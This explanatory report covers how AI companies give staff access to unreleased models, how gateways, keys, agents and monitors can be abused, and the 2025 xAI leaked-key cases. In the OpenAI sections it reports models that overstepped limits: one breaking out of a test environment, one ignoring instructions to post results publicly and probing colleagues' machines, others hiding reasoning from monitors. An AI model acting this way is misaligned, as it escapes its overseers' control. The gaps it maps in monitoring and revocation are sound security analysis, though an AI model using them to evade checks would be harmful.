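# Staff access to unreleased frontier AI models inside AI companies

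## How employees reach a model before it is released

Internal deployment means making an AI model available only inside the company that built it, before or instead of releasing it. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do this. Their employees chat with a new model, call it from their own programs and let it work on the company's code, often for weeks or months while the public still has the previous version. An outsider who obtains an employee's login, or a key left in a file, may be able to send the new model questions without stealing the model itself. Public AI services face intruders of this kind every day and have defences against them. It is less clear whether a company can protect its internal service equally well, and whether that would be enough for a model that nobody outside is supposed to have.

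*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition close to the one above, and several later writers share it. Others use broader definitions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes released models that run internally with wider permissions or fewer safety filters. This last case matters for security because developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards and comply with nearly any request. Such a version may share its name with a public product, but outsiders have no legitimate way to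 reach it.

### Why companies do it

Companies give employees early access partly to test the model. Employees who use a model for real work find strengths and faults that prepared tests miss, and their complaints shape the product. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with unusually strong hacking skills, many of the company's scored tests were too easy for the model. Anthropic therefore relied partly on reports from internal users, while warning that such reports are subjective.

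The other reason is that the models are useful. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described heavy internal use for coding and data generation. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. They also cite Anthropic's figure of a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company with a tool like that may prefer not to sell it to competitors.

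Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that some models would only ever be used inside the company, and this has since happened. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic staff used an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and agentic work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and that people at both were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage between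 research and external deployment.

### One request, from laptop to log

AI companies publish little about how their internal services are built, so this example is invented, based on how large firms commonly set up such services. An engineer called Maya wants to use an unreleased model to find out why a program crashes.

Maya starts at her laptop. It is a managed device, meaning that the company has registered and configured it and can check its condition before letting it connect. Malicious software on the laptop can read what she types. It can also copy the small file her browser uses to prove that she has already logged in, which may let a thief get in without her password.

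Maya then logs in through single sign-on (SSO), a login service whose approval many separate applications accept. She enters a password and touches a hardware key, and the service issues a temporary token in her name. With SSO, the company doesn't have to guard fifty separate logins, but an attacker who steals one session can get into many applications. The attacker might capture the session with a fake login page, or call the help desk and talk them into resetting the account. Sometimes the company forgets to close the account of a contractor who has left.

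Her question now travels to an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's outputs. In a careful design, the only endpoint she can reach belongs to an inference gateway, a single checkpoint that every request must pass. The gateway checks her access token and her device, then looks for an entitlement, which is a recorded permission for one person or program to use a particular model. It also meters use by counting each user's queries and tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. An entitlement may cover all staff when only twenty people need it, or remain active after the project ends. Worse, some requests may bypass the gateway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, then still being built, to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so some internal requests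 could presumably run with fewer safeguards than others.

The gateway forwards requests to the model server, a group of machines that hold the model's weights in memory and compute the answer. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model. The server usually doesn't check who Maya is, because the gateway should already have done so. Someone who can reach the server directly can therefore bypass that check. If a flaw in the serving software also lets an intruder run commands on the machine, the intruder may be able to steal the weights as well as use the model.

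The system sends the answer back to Maya and logs her name, the time, the model, her question and the output. Logging fails if nobody keeps or reads the logs. The logs are also a target, because anyone who can open them can read the model's outputs without querying the model.

It is unclear how well companies keep these logs. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), only one company ticked the option for logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. Another pointed to its general policy instead of ticking boxes, so the true number may have been higher. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that outsiders should assume a company does not see all of its own internal use unless it specifically says it does. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, but monitoring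 that looks for misbehavior by the model may not catch misuse by employees.

### Chat pages, keys, agents and improvised servers

Maya could have put the same question to the same model in several ways, and they are not equally easy to abuse.

A chat page is the most guarded way for employees to reach an unreleased model. It requires single sign-on (SSO), its sessions expire, and it is suited to a person typing. An intruder with a live session can automate the page with a script, but thousands of questions an hour from a chat account would look unusual to anyone who checks.

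An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with every request. It is normally a bearer credential, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it without proving they own it. Since no person is present when the program runs, access can't depend on someone touching a hardware key. Programmers paste keys into scripts and configuration files, then share the files. A key may stay valid for months, and requests can run in parallel at all hours without looking strange because programs normally run that way.

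A coding agent is a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code in a loop, so one instruction from an employee may set off hundreds of requests. This makes heavy traffic normal and a thief's queries harder to pick out. The agent also keeps a credential wherever it runs, whether on the employee's laptop or on a rented cloud machine. Anyone who takes over the agent gets access to the model and to whatever else the agent is allowed to access. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code.

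Researchers can also start a server by hand. Suppose a researcher wants to try yesterday's snapshot of a model still in training, which the gateway does not offer yet. The researcher loads the weights onto a spare machine, starts open-source serving software and sends the address to the team. Such software often runs without a login unless someone switches one on. The resulting endpoint has no SSO, entitlements or metering, and perhaps no log, and the security team may not know it exists. It may also serve a helpful-only version of the model, since Anthropic confirms that such versions exist alongside the ordinary ones during training. Fewer people can create this kind of access, because it requires permission to load the weights, but anyone who can reach the running server's address can use the model.

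### What access gives an intruder, compared with the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights takes the model out of the developer's control entirely, as Delaney and colleagues put it. They can run it on their own hardware for as long as they like and train away its safety measures. If someone only has access to the model, the developer can revoke it. The evaluation group METR noted in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that withdrawing a model from an API, or stopping its internal use, ends the risks that come from that use, whereas trained weights remain a risk for as long as someone could steal them.

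A company can shut off its staff's access to an unreleased model. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had paused internal access to one after the model behaved in unwanted ways, built new monitoring and then restored limited access. A company could cut off a thief in the same way if it noticed the theft.

Access is also slow by comparison. Say the gateway caps each user at 100 tokens a second. A thief who ran one stolen account flat out for a week would collect about 60 million tokens, and every one of them would pass through the company's meter. With the weights, the only limit is how much hardware the thief can find. (Access has one advantage here, in that the thief needs no hardware at all. The company pays for the computing.)

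Cancelling a credential ends an intruder's access to a model, but the intruder keeps any outputs already obtained. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An intruder who used it to find a few such flaws in one night would still know them after the company closed the account. For outputs that are worth stealing on their own, the difference between temporary access to a model and having a copy of it is less reassuring than it seems.

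Delaney and colleagues largely set aside outside hackers, reasoning that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That seems right about weights, but not about access. Once a model is public, anyone can pay to query it, so an employee's login is worth stealing mainly for access to versions with fewer filters. Before release, the internal service may be the only place where anyone can query the model. The value of a stolen login therefore depends a good deal on how long the model remains unreleased.

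### How long models stay inside

The best-documented case is Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version for internal use on 24 February 2026, after a day of checks that it had never before required at that stage, and announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues base their finding of "at least six weeks" on this 42-day gap. The "at least" is fair because somebody had to run the model during the checks. Access remained restricted after the announcement, as Anthropic gave the model only to a small set of partners and did not plan a general release.

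Earlier figures are rougher and do not all measure the same thing. Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues both give about six months of internal use for GPT-4, based on OpenAI's technical report. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the safety group Redwood Research, counts about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining, the long first phase of training, to its release. Buck gives ten months of secrecy for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but counts from the earliest known date of a project called Q*, so part of that time was presumably development. Stix and colleagues mention Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024.

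The only figure available for GPT-5 is the three weeks of access that METR had as an outside tester before release. Employees may well have had the model for longer. Buck thinks competition has shortened the wait before release, because a company that held back a leading model for seven months would give rivals time to catch up. In the same post, Buck accepts that the wait could lengthen again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals. The accounts of Model 2 and of the debate over internal-only models suggest longer waits, at least for some models. If a model is never released, the internal service remains the only way to use it, for as long as the company runs that service.

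### How many people have access

There is almost no public information on which employees, or how many, can use a model before its release. Stix and colleagues could only outline possibilities, ranging from the whole company (perhaps with contractors) to selected teams or a few executives. Anthropic reports "widespread internal use" of Mythos Preview but gives no number. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the approximate number and seniority of employees with access. Delaney and colleagues ask for more detail, with separate counts of staff and contractors who can query a model, fine-tune it or access its weights, and a count of those who can use versions with reduced filters. They propose that companies share such details mainly with regulators in confidence, because describing the defences could help a malicious insider.

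The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's models through the platforms on which Anthropic collects human feedback. These were outside workers, so access to a company's models can extend far beyond its payroll. The figure doesn't show how many employees can open an unreleased model.

### Four threats

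An intruder who finds the address of an open endpoint, typically a server that a researcher improvised, can reach the model without deception. Stronger passwords don't help, because the endpoint doesn't use them. The company has to know which endpoints exist and route all access to them through the gateway.

An outsider with an employee's stolen credential can pass every check on that employee's name, and the log attributes the outsider's actions to the employee. Companies can limit the damage by using credentials that expire quickly or work only from the employee's own laptop, and by having someone monitor metered usage for behaviour unlike the employee's.

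An insider can copy a model's abilities using valid access and an approved laptop, with queries that may each look like ordinary work. The usual method would be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation takes many outputs, so metering might catch it, though a coding agent's ordinary traffic can hide it well. Vetting offers only limited protection. Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents in particular are hard to catch, and they quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company admits that defending against sophisticated insiders requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

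An insider can leak a secret with far less model output than it takes to copy the model's abilities. A screenshot of one striking answer or a remark over dinner about what the new model can do is enough, and counting tokens will not reveal either. Buck writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what look like leaks of important proprietary information, and that friends at one company are often a good source of gossip about another.

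## How OpenAI and Anthropic open a new model to their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a fair amount about deciding when a new model is ready for staff to use. Most of it concerns whether the model follows instructions and whether a monitor would notice if it tried to get around a restriction. The companies say much less about which employees get access, who approves them and when their access ends. That gap matters for theft because a model that behaves perfectly will work as well for someone with a stolen login as for an employee.

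### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI described its process in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 summarized it at length in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A model starts in the research stage, when staff train, test and use it inside an isolated environment. In internal deployment, staff use it for everyday work outside that environment. In external deployment, OpenAI releases it to customers. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

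OpenAI believes that training a model to behave as its developers intend (alignment) can't yet prevent harm by itself during research, so it relies on isolation instead. Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can touch, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for ways through these barriers.

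OpenAI tightened its research rules in August 2026, after one of its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also acted on early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its highest risk level for hacking. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, small classifiers now read a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything odd to automated investigators, which search the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft or unauthorised access. A serious alert pages the security and research teams, who must pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing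 power as the monitored models use.

OpenAI acknowledges that deploying a model internally changes the risk considerably. A model in the staff version of ChatGPT can reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and others replay records of employees' Codex sessions. OpenAI also adds classifiers that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they are for the public. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, a feature that sends risky-looking actions back to the user.

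A thief with an ordinary staff login would therefore face the same filters as a paying customer, at least on this version of the model. OpenAI also monitors all frontier-model output at this stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company looks especially for data leaving its systems or secrets going to an unauthorised destination. This monitoring should catch an agent that uploads files, but it seems less likely to catch a person who copies answers out of a chat window.

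Several groups are involved in the decision to move a model up a stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, allows the company to approve a model for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must then record why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions might make that reasoning invalid.

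OpenAI has proposed a stricter process for training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training, may continue. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety argument, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A similar rule for staff access could make a named person answer for the list of users.

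### Stopping a model that is already running

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register of every research job that draws on a model, including training, testing and data processing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the server checks whether it still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Because the server blocks the request, this works even if the researcher didn't build an off switch into the program. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of recent permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request it covers until it works again.

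A stolen account running at 100 tokens a second, the rate assumed earlier, would produce about 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, or a few pages of text. The delay before anyone gives the order can be far longer. On 20 September, before Control Room was announced, OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent's behaviour in training within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours later. At the same rate, a stolen account could produce about 900,000 tokens in two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule from August seems to have required a much earlier pause, unless nobody rated the alert as serious.

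Control Room also stops a job without blocking the user who started it. A thief with a stolen login could start another job, so a company that suspects a theft has to cancel the login as well. 凤凰网 reports that the system applies to all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is being extended to the rest, while the public service has its own means of taking a model down. An employee's conversation in the staff version of ChatGPT is neither a research job nor part of the public service, and it isn't obvious which system would stop it.

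### The model OpenAI took back

OpenAI has withdrawn a model from its staff at least once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored the model. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

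In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules and posted them on GitHub, a public code site. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cited the idea, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model built by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Pausing access to the unreleased model could not undo the disclosure.

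OpenAI paused internal use and rebuilt the safeguards. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. Among the cases they missed, all of which OpenAI judged minor, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to get into some that belonged to other employees. (From an intruder, the same behaviour would be rather more alarming.)

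OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the pause and the decision to publish, but thought the company had failed to grasp how grave the situation was.

The episode is good evidence that a company can revoke internal access to a model. Withdrawal was easier because OpenAI had kept the group of users small from the start. OpenAI can now also pause a single session without cutting off other users.

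The new monitor is less useful against theft. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model carry on. This works if the user is Maya, the engineer in the earlier example, and she is surprised by what her agent has been doing. But if a thief is using Maya's account, the alert goes to the thief. Auto-Review has the same weakness, because it also relies on the user to be honest.

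### Anthropic's day of checks

Anthropic's main published check before wide internal use of a new model is a 24-hour review, which it introduced for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic mentions the review in a procedural note in the model's system card, its public report on the model's abilities and risks. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked.

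During those 24 hours Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agentic tools, such as the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, the reviewers came from the alignment and security teams and from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unsigned set of notes, reports about a dozen quick assessments run in parallel. One tested whether the model would try to copy its own weights out of the company, and another looked for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. The team also replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, to see what the new model would do.

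Putting the barrier at agentic tools makes sense if the worry is that the model will do something reckless, since a model that can run commands can do more damage than one that can only talk. It makes less sense against theft, because a thief who wants to know how to break into a particular operating system may need only a chat window.

A day is also a short time. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview occurred on earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic describes the final model as "greatly improved". Staff who use a model before release may be using it before the worst faults are gone.

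Anthropic seems to have loosened the limits after the review. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company as saying that it had come to use the model broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction than we gave prior models". Affordances here are the things a model has permission to do. Anthropic's explanation was that it considered Mythos Preview more reliable than any earlier model. A more reliable model doesn't make employees' accounts harder to steal, and if anything, an account that lets the model do more with less supervision is more useful to an intruder.

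Anthropic kept watching the model by collecting casual reports from pilot users and running automated monitoring over past sessions. Three days after the date on its risk report for the model, Anthropic corrected a passage about how it had tested the automated monitoring. The simulated attacks had covered one key component, not the full system.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", corrected from "low" in June 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* that in October Anthropic removed live internet access from all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch models looking for loopholes.

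### Checks on the model and checks on the user

Both companies describe in some detail how they check a model's behaviour. OpenAI added to its account in December with *How we measure alignment* (2026), which treats monitoring of internal use as one of its main sources of evidence about how models behave.

The companies' public statements about who may use a new model are mostly vague. OpenAI wrote of "limited internal use" of its long-running model, but didn't say how many people could use it or how they were chosen. Anthropic wrote that it had come to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly". Outsiders can't tell whether an employee gets access automatically or has to ask for it, or whether access lapses when the employee's project ends. The companies may well have good internal rules and reasons not to publish them, but outsiders can't check rules they haven't seen.

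OpenAI is more specific about weights. It protects the weights of unreleased models with encryption and continuous monitoring, and lists multi-factor authentication, detailed logging and approval by more than one person among its access controls. Requiring more than one person's approval is practical for weights, which few employees ever need to open, but would be hard for every question a programmer asks a chatbot. This is presumably part of why access to the model's answers is looser.

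Checks on behaviour could still help catch a thief. A company that reads all its internal traffic already has the data it would need to notice that someone else has taken over an account, and a classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks will also block an intruder's request. But these monitors are meant mainly to detect misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to investigations, followed by a human response. An insider who patiently asks a well-behaved model reasonable questions might not trigger any of the four.

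A stolen account could also be hard to spot from its token count alone, because some legitimate projects are so large. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI does search across accounts for people trying to distil its models, but 日本時事新聞 lists that search among the measures for released models.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

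By November 2026 some employees at both companies wanted to withhold the strongest models from release altogether. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate told Mills that recent models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

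Keeping the models inside the company is the middle course. In one version, outsiders would still benefit from products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without using the underlying model directly. According to Faisal, neither company has announced a permanent end to public releases. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

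An internal-only policy keeps a model away from members of the public who would misuse it, but it does little about a model that misbehaves, because staff use exposes the company's code and internal messages to the model. Anthropic's spokesperson seems to have had this in mind when replying that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release".

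Theft may even become more attractive when a model never goes on sale, because no public release will reduce the value of a stolen login. These models are strong. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

An internal-only model would also never reach OpenAI's third stage, where the company does some of its most thorough checking. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It could choose to do all of this for an internal model, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't clearly commit it to doing so. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

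## xAI's leaked API keys, 2025

In 2025, two people published working API keys for models at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, apparently by accident. Anyone who found either key could query models that xAI kept for its own use.

### An employee's key

On 2 March 2025 an automated scanner found an xAI key on GitHub. The scanner belongs to GitGuardian, a separate security company that searches public code for leaked passwords and keys. According to GitGuardian, the key was in an .env file, a settings file where programmers put secrets to keep them out of the program itself. Such a file should stay private, but this one was in a public repository, where anyone can read and copy the code. The scanner emailed the person who had uploaded the file, whose address ended in x.ai.

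About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the same key and posted about it on LinkedIn, tagging GitGuardian. GitGuardian's staff found that the key still worked on 30 April. The next day, the journalist Brian Krebs reported this on KrebsOnSecurity (2025) and identified the key's owner as a member of xAI's technical staff.

The key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (trained further by xAI for a particular purpose). GitGuardian thought that one, grok-2.5V, was unreleased and that another, research-grok-2p5v-1018, was still in development. Others had names like grok-spacex-2024-11-04 and tweet-rejector. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told Krebs that some seemed to be fine-tuned on data from SpaceX or Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies.

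The Grok versions that GitGuardian named all belong to the Grok 2 generation, and xAI had launched Grok 3 in February. Unless the rest of the list included a newer model, a thief could probably have done little more than an ordinary user of the public chatbot. The companies' private data may have been more valuable to a thief. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, and GitGuardian thought careful questions could have drawn out trade secrets, though it didn't try this and was guessing about the training data. If tweet-rejector screened posts, as its name suggests, someone could also have tested posts against it until one got through.

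In Krebs's report, Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested that an attacker might alter a model or plant code in xAI's supply chain. Neither account shows that the key allowed this. Caturegli saw no sign that it gave access to government or user data.

### A key from a government office

The second leak came on 13 July 2025, when Marko Elez uploaded a script called agent.py to GitHub with an xAI key inside it. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting team. Whittaker (2025) noted in *DOGE staffer with access to Americans’ personal data* that Elez had worked on sensitive systems at several agencies. Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the key gave access to at least 52 models.

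The newest model was grok-4-0709, created four days before the leak. xAI had already released Grok 4 by the time of the leak, although CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* describes the 52 models as in development. The name grok-4-0709 alone is therefore poor evidence that the key gave access to any unreleased model, and the published reports don't list the other 51.

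They also don't explain why Elez had the key. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining DOGE, so it may have been left over from an earlier job, in which case xAI should have cancelled it when that job ended. xAI may equally have issued it for his government work.

Krebs's July article says that a DOGE worker leaked the first key as well, and CPO Magazine repeats the claim. But Krebs's own report from May and the x.ai email address both point to an xAI employee. If an employee leaked it, the first leak was a failure of xAI's control over its own staff's access, rather than the fault of a careless outside partner.

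xAI revoked the first key around 1 May 2025, within hours of answering GitGuardian's direct report. It is unclear when xAI revoked the second. Elez's repository disappeared soon after Caturegli sent Elez an email, but the key still worked the next day. An undated article, Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk*, also describes it as active. xAI may well have cancelled it soon afterwards, but there seems to be no public record of that. Deleting the repository would not have been enough, since anyone who had already copied the key could go on using it.

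### Why one string opened so much

Both keys were bearer credentials, so they worked for anyone who held them. GitGuardian warned xAI that a stranger could use the first one "with the identity of the user". *Security*, in the developer documentation of xAI (now called SpaceXSI), still shows customers how to send a key as a bearer token. A thief with such a key can skip the login and laptop check that Maya, the engineer in the earlier example, has to pass.

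The keys also worked from outside the company. xAI seems to have offered its public and private models through the same API and used each account's permissions to control which models it could use. This employee's account simply had access to more models than a customer's. xAI could have had every defence that a public API normally has and still been exposed, because those defences let in anyone with a valid key.

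A key that gives access to every model is convenient for a researcher who compares models all day, and one that never expires won't interrupt a program that runs overnight. Both features also help anyone who steals the key. At the same assumed rate of 100 tokens a second, a thief could have drawn about 520 million tokens in the 60 days between the first alert and the revocation. The true limit could have been much higher, but nobody has published it.

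Different changes would have limited different parts of the damage from the first leak:

| Change to the key | What it would have limited | What a thief could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| It expires after one day | Sixty days of use become one day at most, or about 9 million tokens at the assumed rate | Question all the models for that day |
| It opens only the model needed for one project | At least 60 models become one | Use that model for two months |
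| It works only from the company's network | A stranger elsewhere could not have used it | Use it after breaking into that network |
| It has a daily token limit | The thief collects answers more slowly | Get a few valuable answers each day |

The third change would have helped the most here, because the key was public and most people who might find it were outside xAI. Tokens tied to one registered computer would give even more protection.

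xAI offers some of these controls. GitGuardian's *X AI API Key*, a technical reference page, records that a customer can restrict an xAI key to chosen models and functions, but not to chosen network addresses. The page is undated, so the model and function restrictions may not have existed in March 2025. If they did, someone at xAI could have used them to make this key far less useful before it leaked.

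### Sixty days after the first alert

GitGuardian's scanner detected the key on 2 March but alerted only the employee who had uploaded the file. GitGuardian says this alert "was drowned" among hundreds of others going to developers at the time. Nobody at GitGuardian investigated further, although the x.ai address might have shown them that the key did not belong to an ordinary customer.

It isn't known whether the employee read the email, which may have looked like spam or phishing. The arrangement was weak even if the employee was usually careful, because it relied on one person to notice the message, believe it and cancel the key. GitGuardian could detect the key but not revoke it, and xAI's security team, which could have revoked it, apparently didn't know about the leak.

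GitGuardian had to search for a way to reach that team. Many companies publish a file called security.txt that lists where researchers can report a problem. xAI's main site had none. The one on Musk's social network X had expired in January 2024 and pointed to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. GitGuardian eventually found a likely email address and wrote to it on the morning of 30 April. Twelve hours later, xAI replied and asked it to resubmit the report through the bug bounty programme. A few hours after that, the repository was gone and the key no longer worked.

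So xAI could revoke a key within a day of learning about the leak. xAI didn't tell GitGuardian that it had revoked the key, so it isn't certain whether the email or Caturegli's public post prompted the revocation.

Caturegli told Krebs that the long exposure pointed to "weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring". Key management does seem to have been weak. Whether monitoring was insufficient is harder to judge from outside, because monitoring the account would have shown little if almost nobody was misusing the key. But xAI could have searched GitHub for its own keys, as GitGuardian was already doing.

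After the second leak, Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence, similarly told CPO Magazine that scanning tools can detect this kind of mistake but help only if somebody has a clear process for acting on the alerts.

### Scanners that can cancel a key

Automatic revocation disables a leaked key without relying on the employee. The company that issues the keys gives GitHub a pattern to look for. xAI's keys are easy to recognise because they begin with "xai-". GitHub searches code as it arrives in public repositories and forwards any matches to the company, which can check the key, disable it and then tell the owner.

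OpenAI had this arrangement years before the xAI leaks. GitHub (2021) announced that OpenAI would disable forwarded keys automatically and that the whole process would take "just a few seconds". OpenAI also disables keys it finds elsewhere on the public internet or inside apps in an app store. Anthropic joined in August 2024, when GitHub (2024) said it would forward exposed keys for Anthropic to revoke. At the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier, someone could generate about 1,000 tokens with a key that works for ten seconds.

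However, detection doesn't guarantee revocation. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) explains that a new partner, Resend, may respond to a forwarded key by revoking it or by notifying an administrator. If a company only notifies an administrator, revocation still depends on somebody reading the message.

xAI's customer documentation now says that the company works with GitHub's scanning programme, disables leaked keys and emails their owners. It isn't clear when this began. A key that stayed valid on GitHub for two months suggests that automatic revocation either wasn't running in March 2025 or didn't work for this key.

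GitHub extended two related features to xAI keys shortly after the second leak. On 22 July, GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) announced a test of whether a leaked xAI key still works. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) listed xAI keys as newly covered by push protection, which checks code before accepting it and can stop the upload. GitHub had already turned push protection on by default for public repositories, as ITPro's *Everything you need to know about GitHub's new push protection changes* explains, but it evidently didn't cover xAI's keys when either leak happened.

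Such mistakes are routine. GitGuardian finds about ten xAI keys in every million code uploads it scans, according to its reference page. Most presumably belong to customers, but a scanner that revokes every leaked key would also revoke staff keys, without having to identify them.

This works well for keys in public code, but a key pasted into a chat message or copied from an infected laptop never passes through GitHub's public scanner. The scanner also relies on recognisable patterns, so it will miss tokens that a company invents for a private gateway unless the company registers their format with GitHub. An internal service can therefore have less protection against this mistake than the public API has.

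### What people do with stolen model access

There is a market for stolen access to AI models. Microsoft sued one group of alleged sellers in December 2024, and in early 2025 it made the case public and named four people it accused of developing the group's tools. According to Microsoft, the group, which it calls Storm-2139, gathered customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group allegedly then resold the access, with instructions for producing content the services forbid, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

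Those credentials belonged to paying customers and gave access to models already on sale. Buyers wanted to use the models under someone else's name, at someone else's expense and without the usual restrictions. A key to an unreleased model could offer the same advantages, along with abilities not available from any legitimate seller. A staff key to a helpful-only version would be especially attractive to these buyers.

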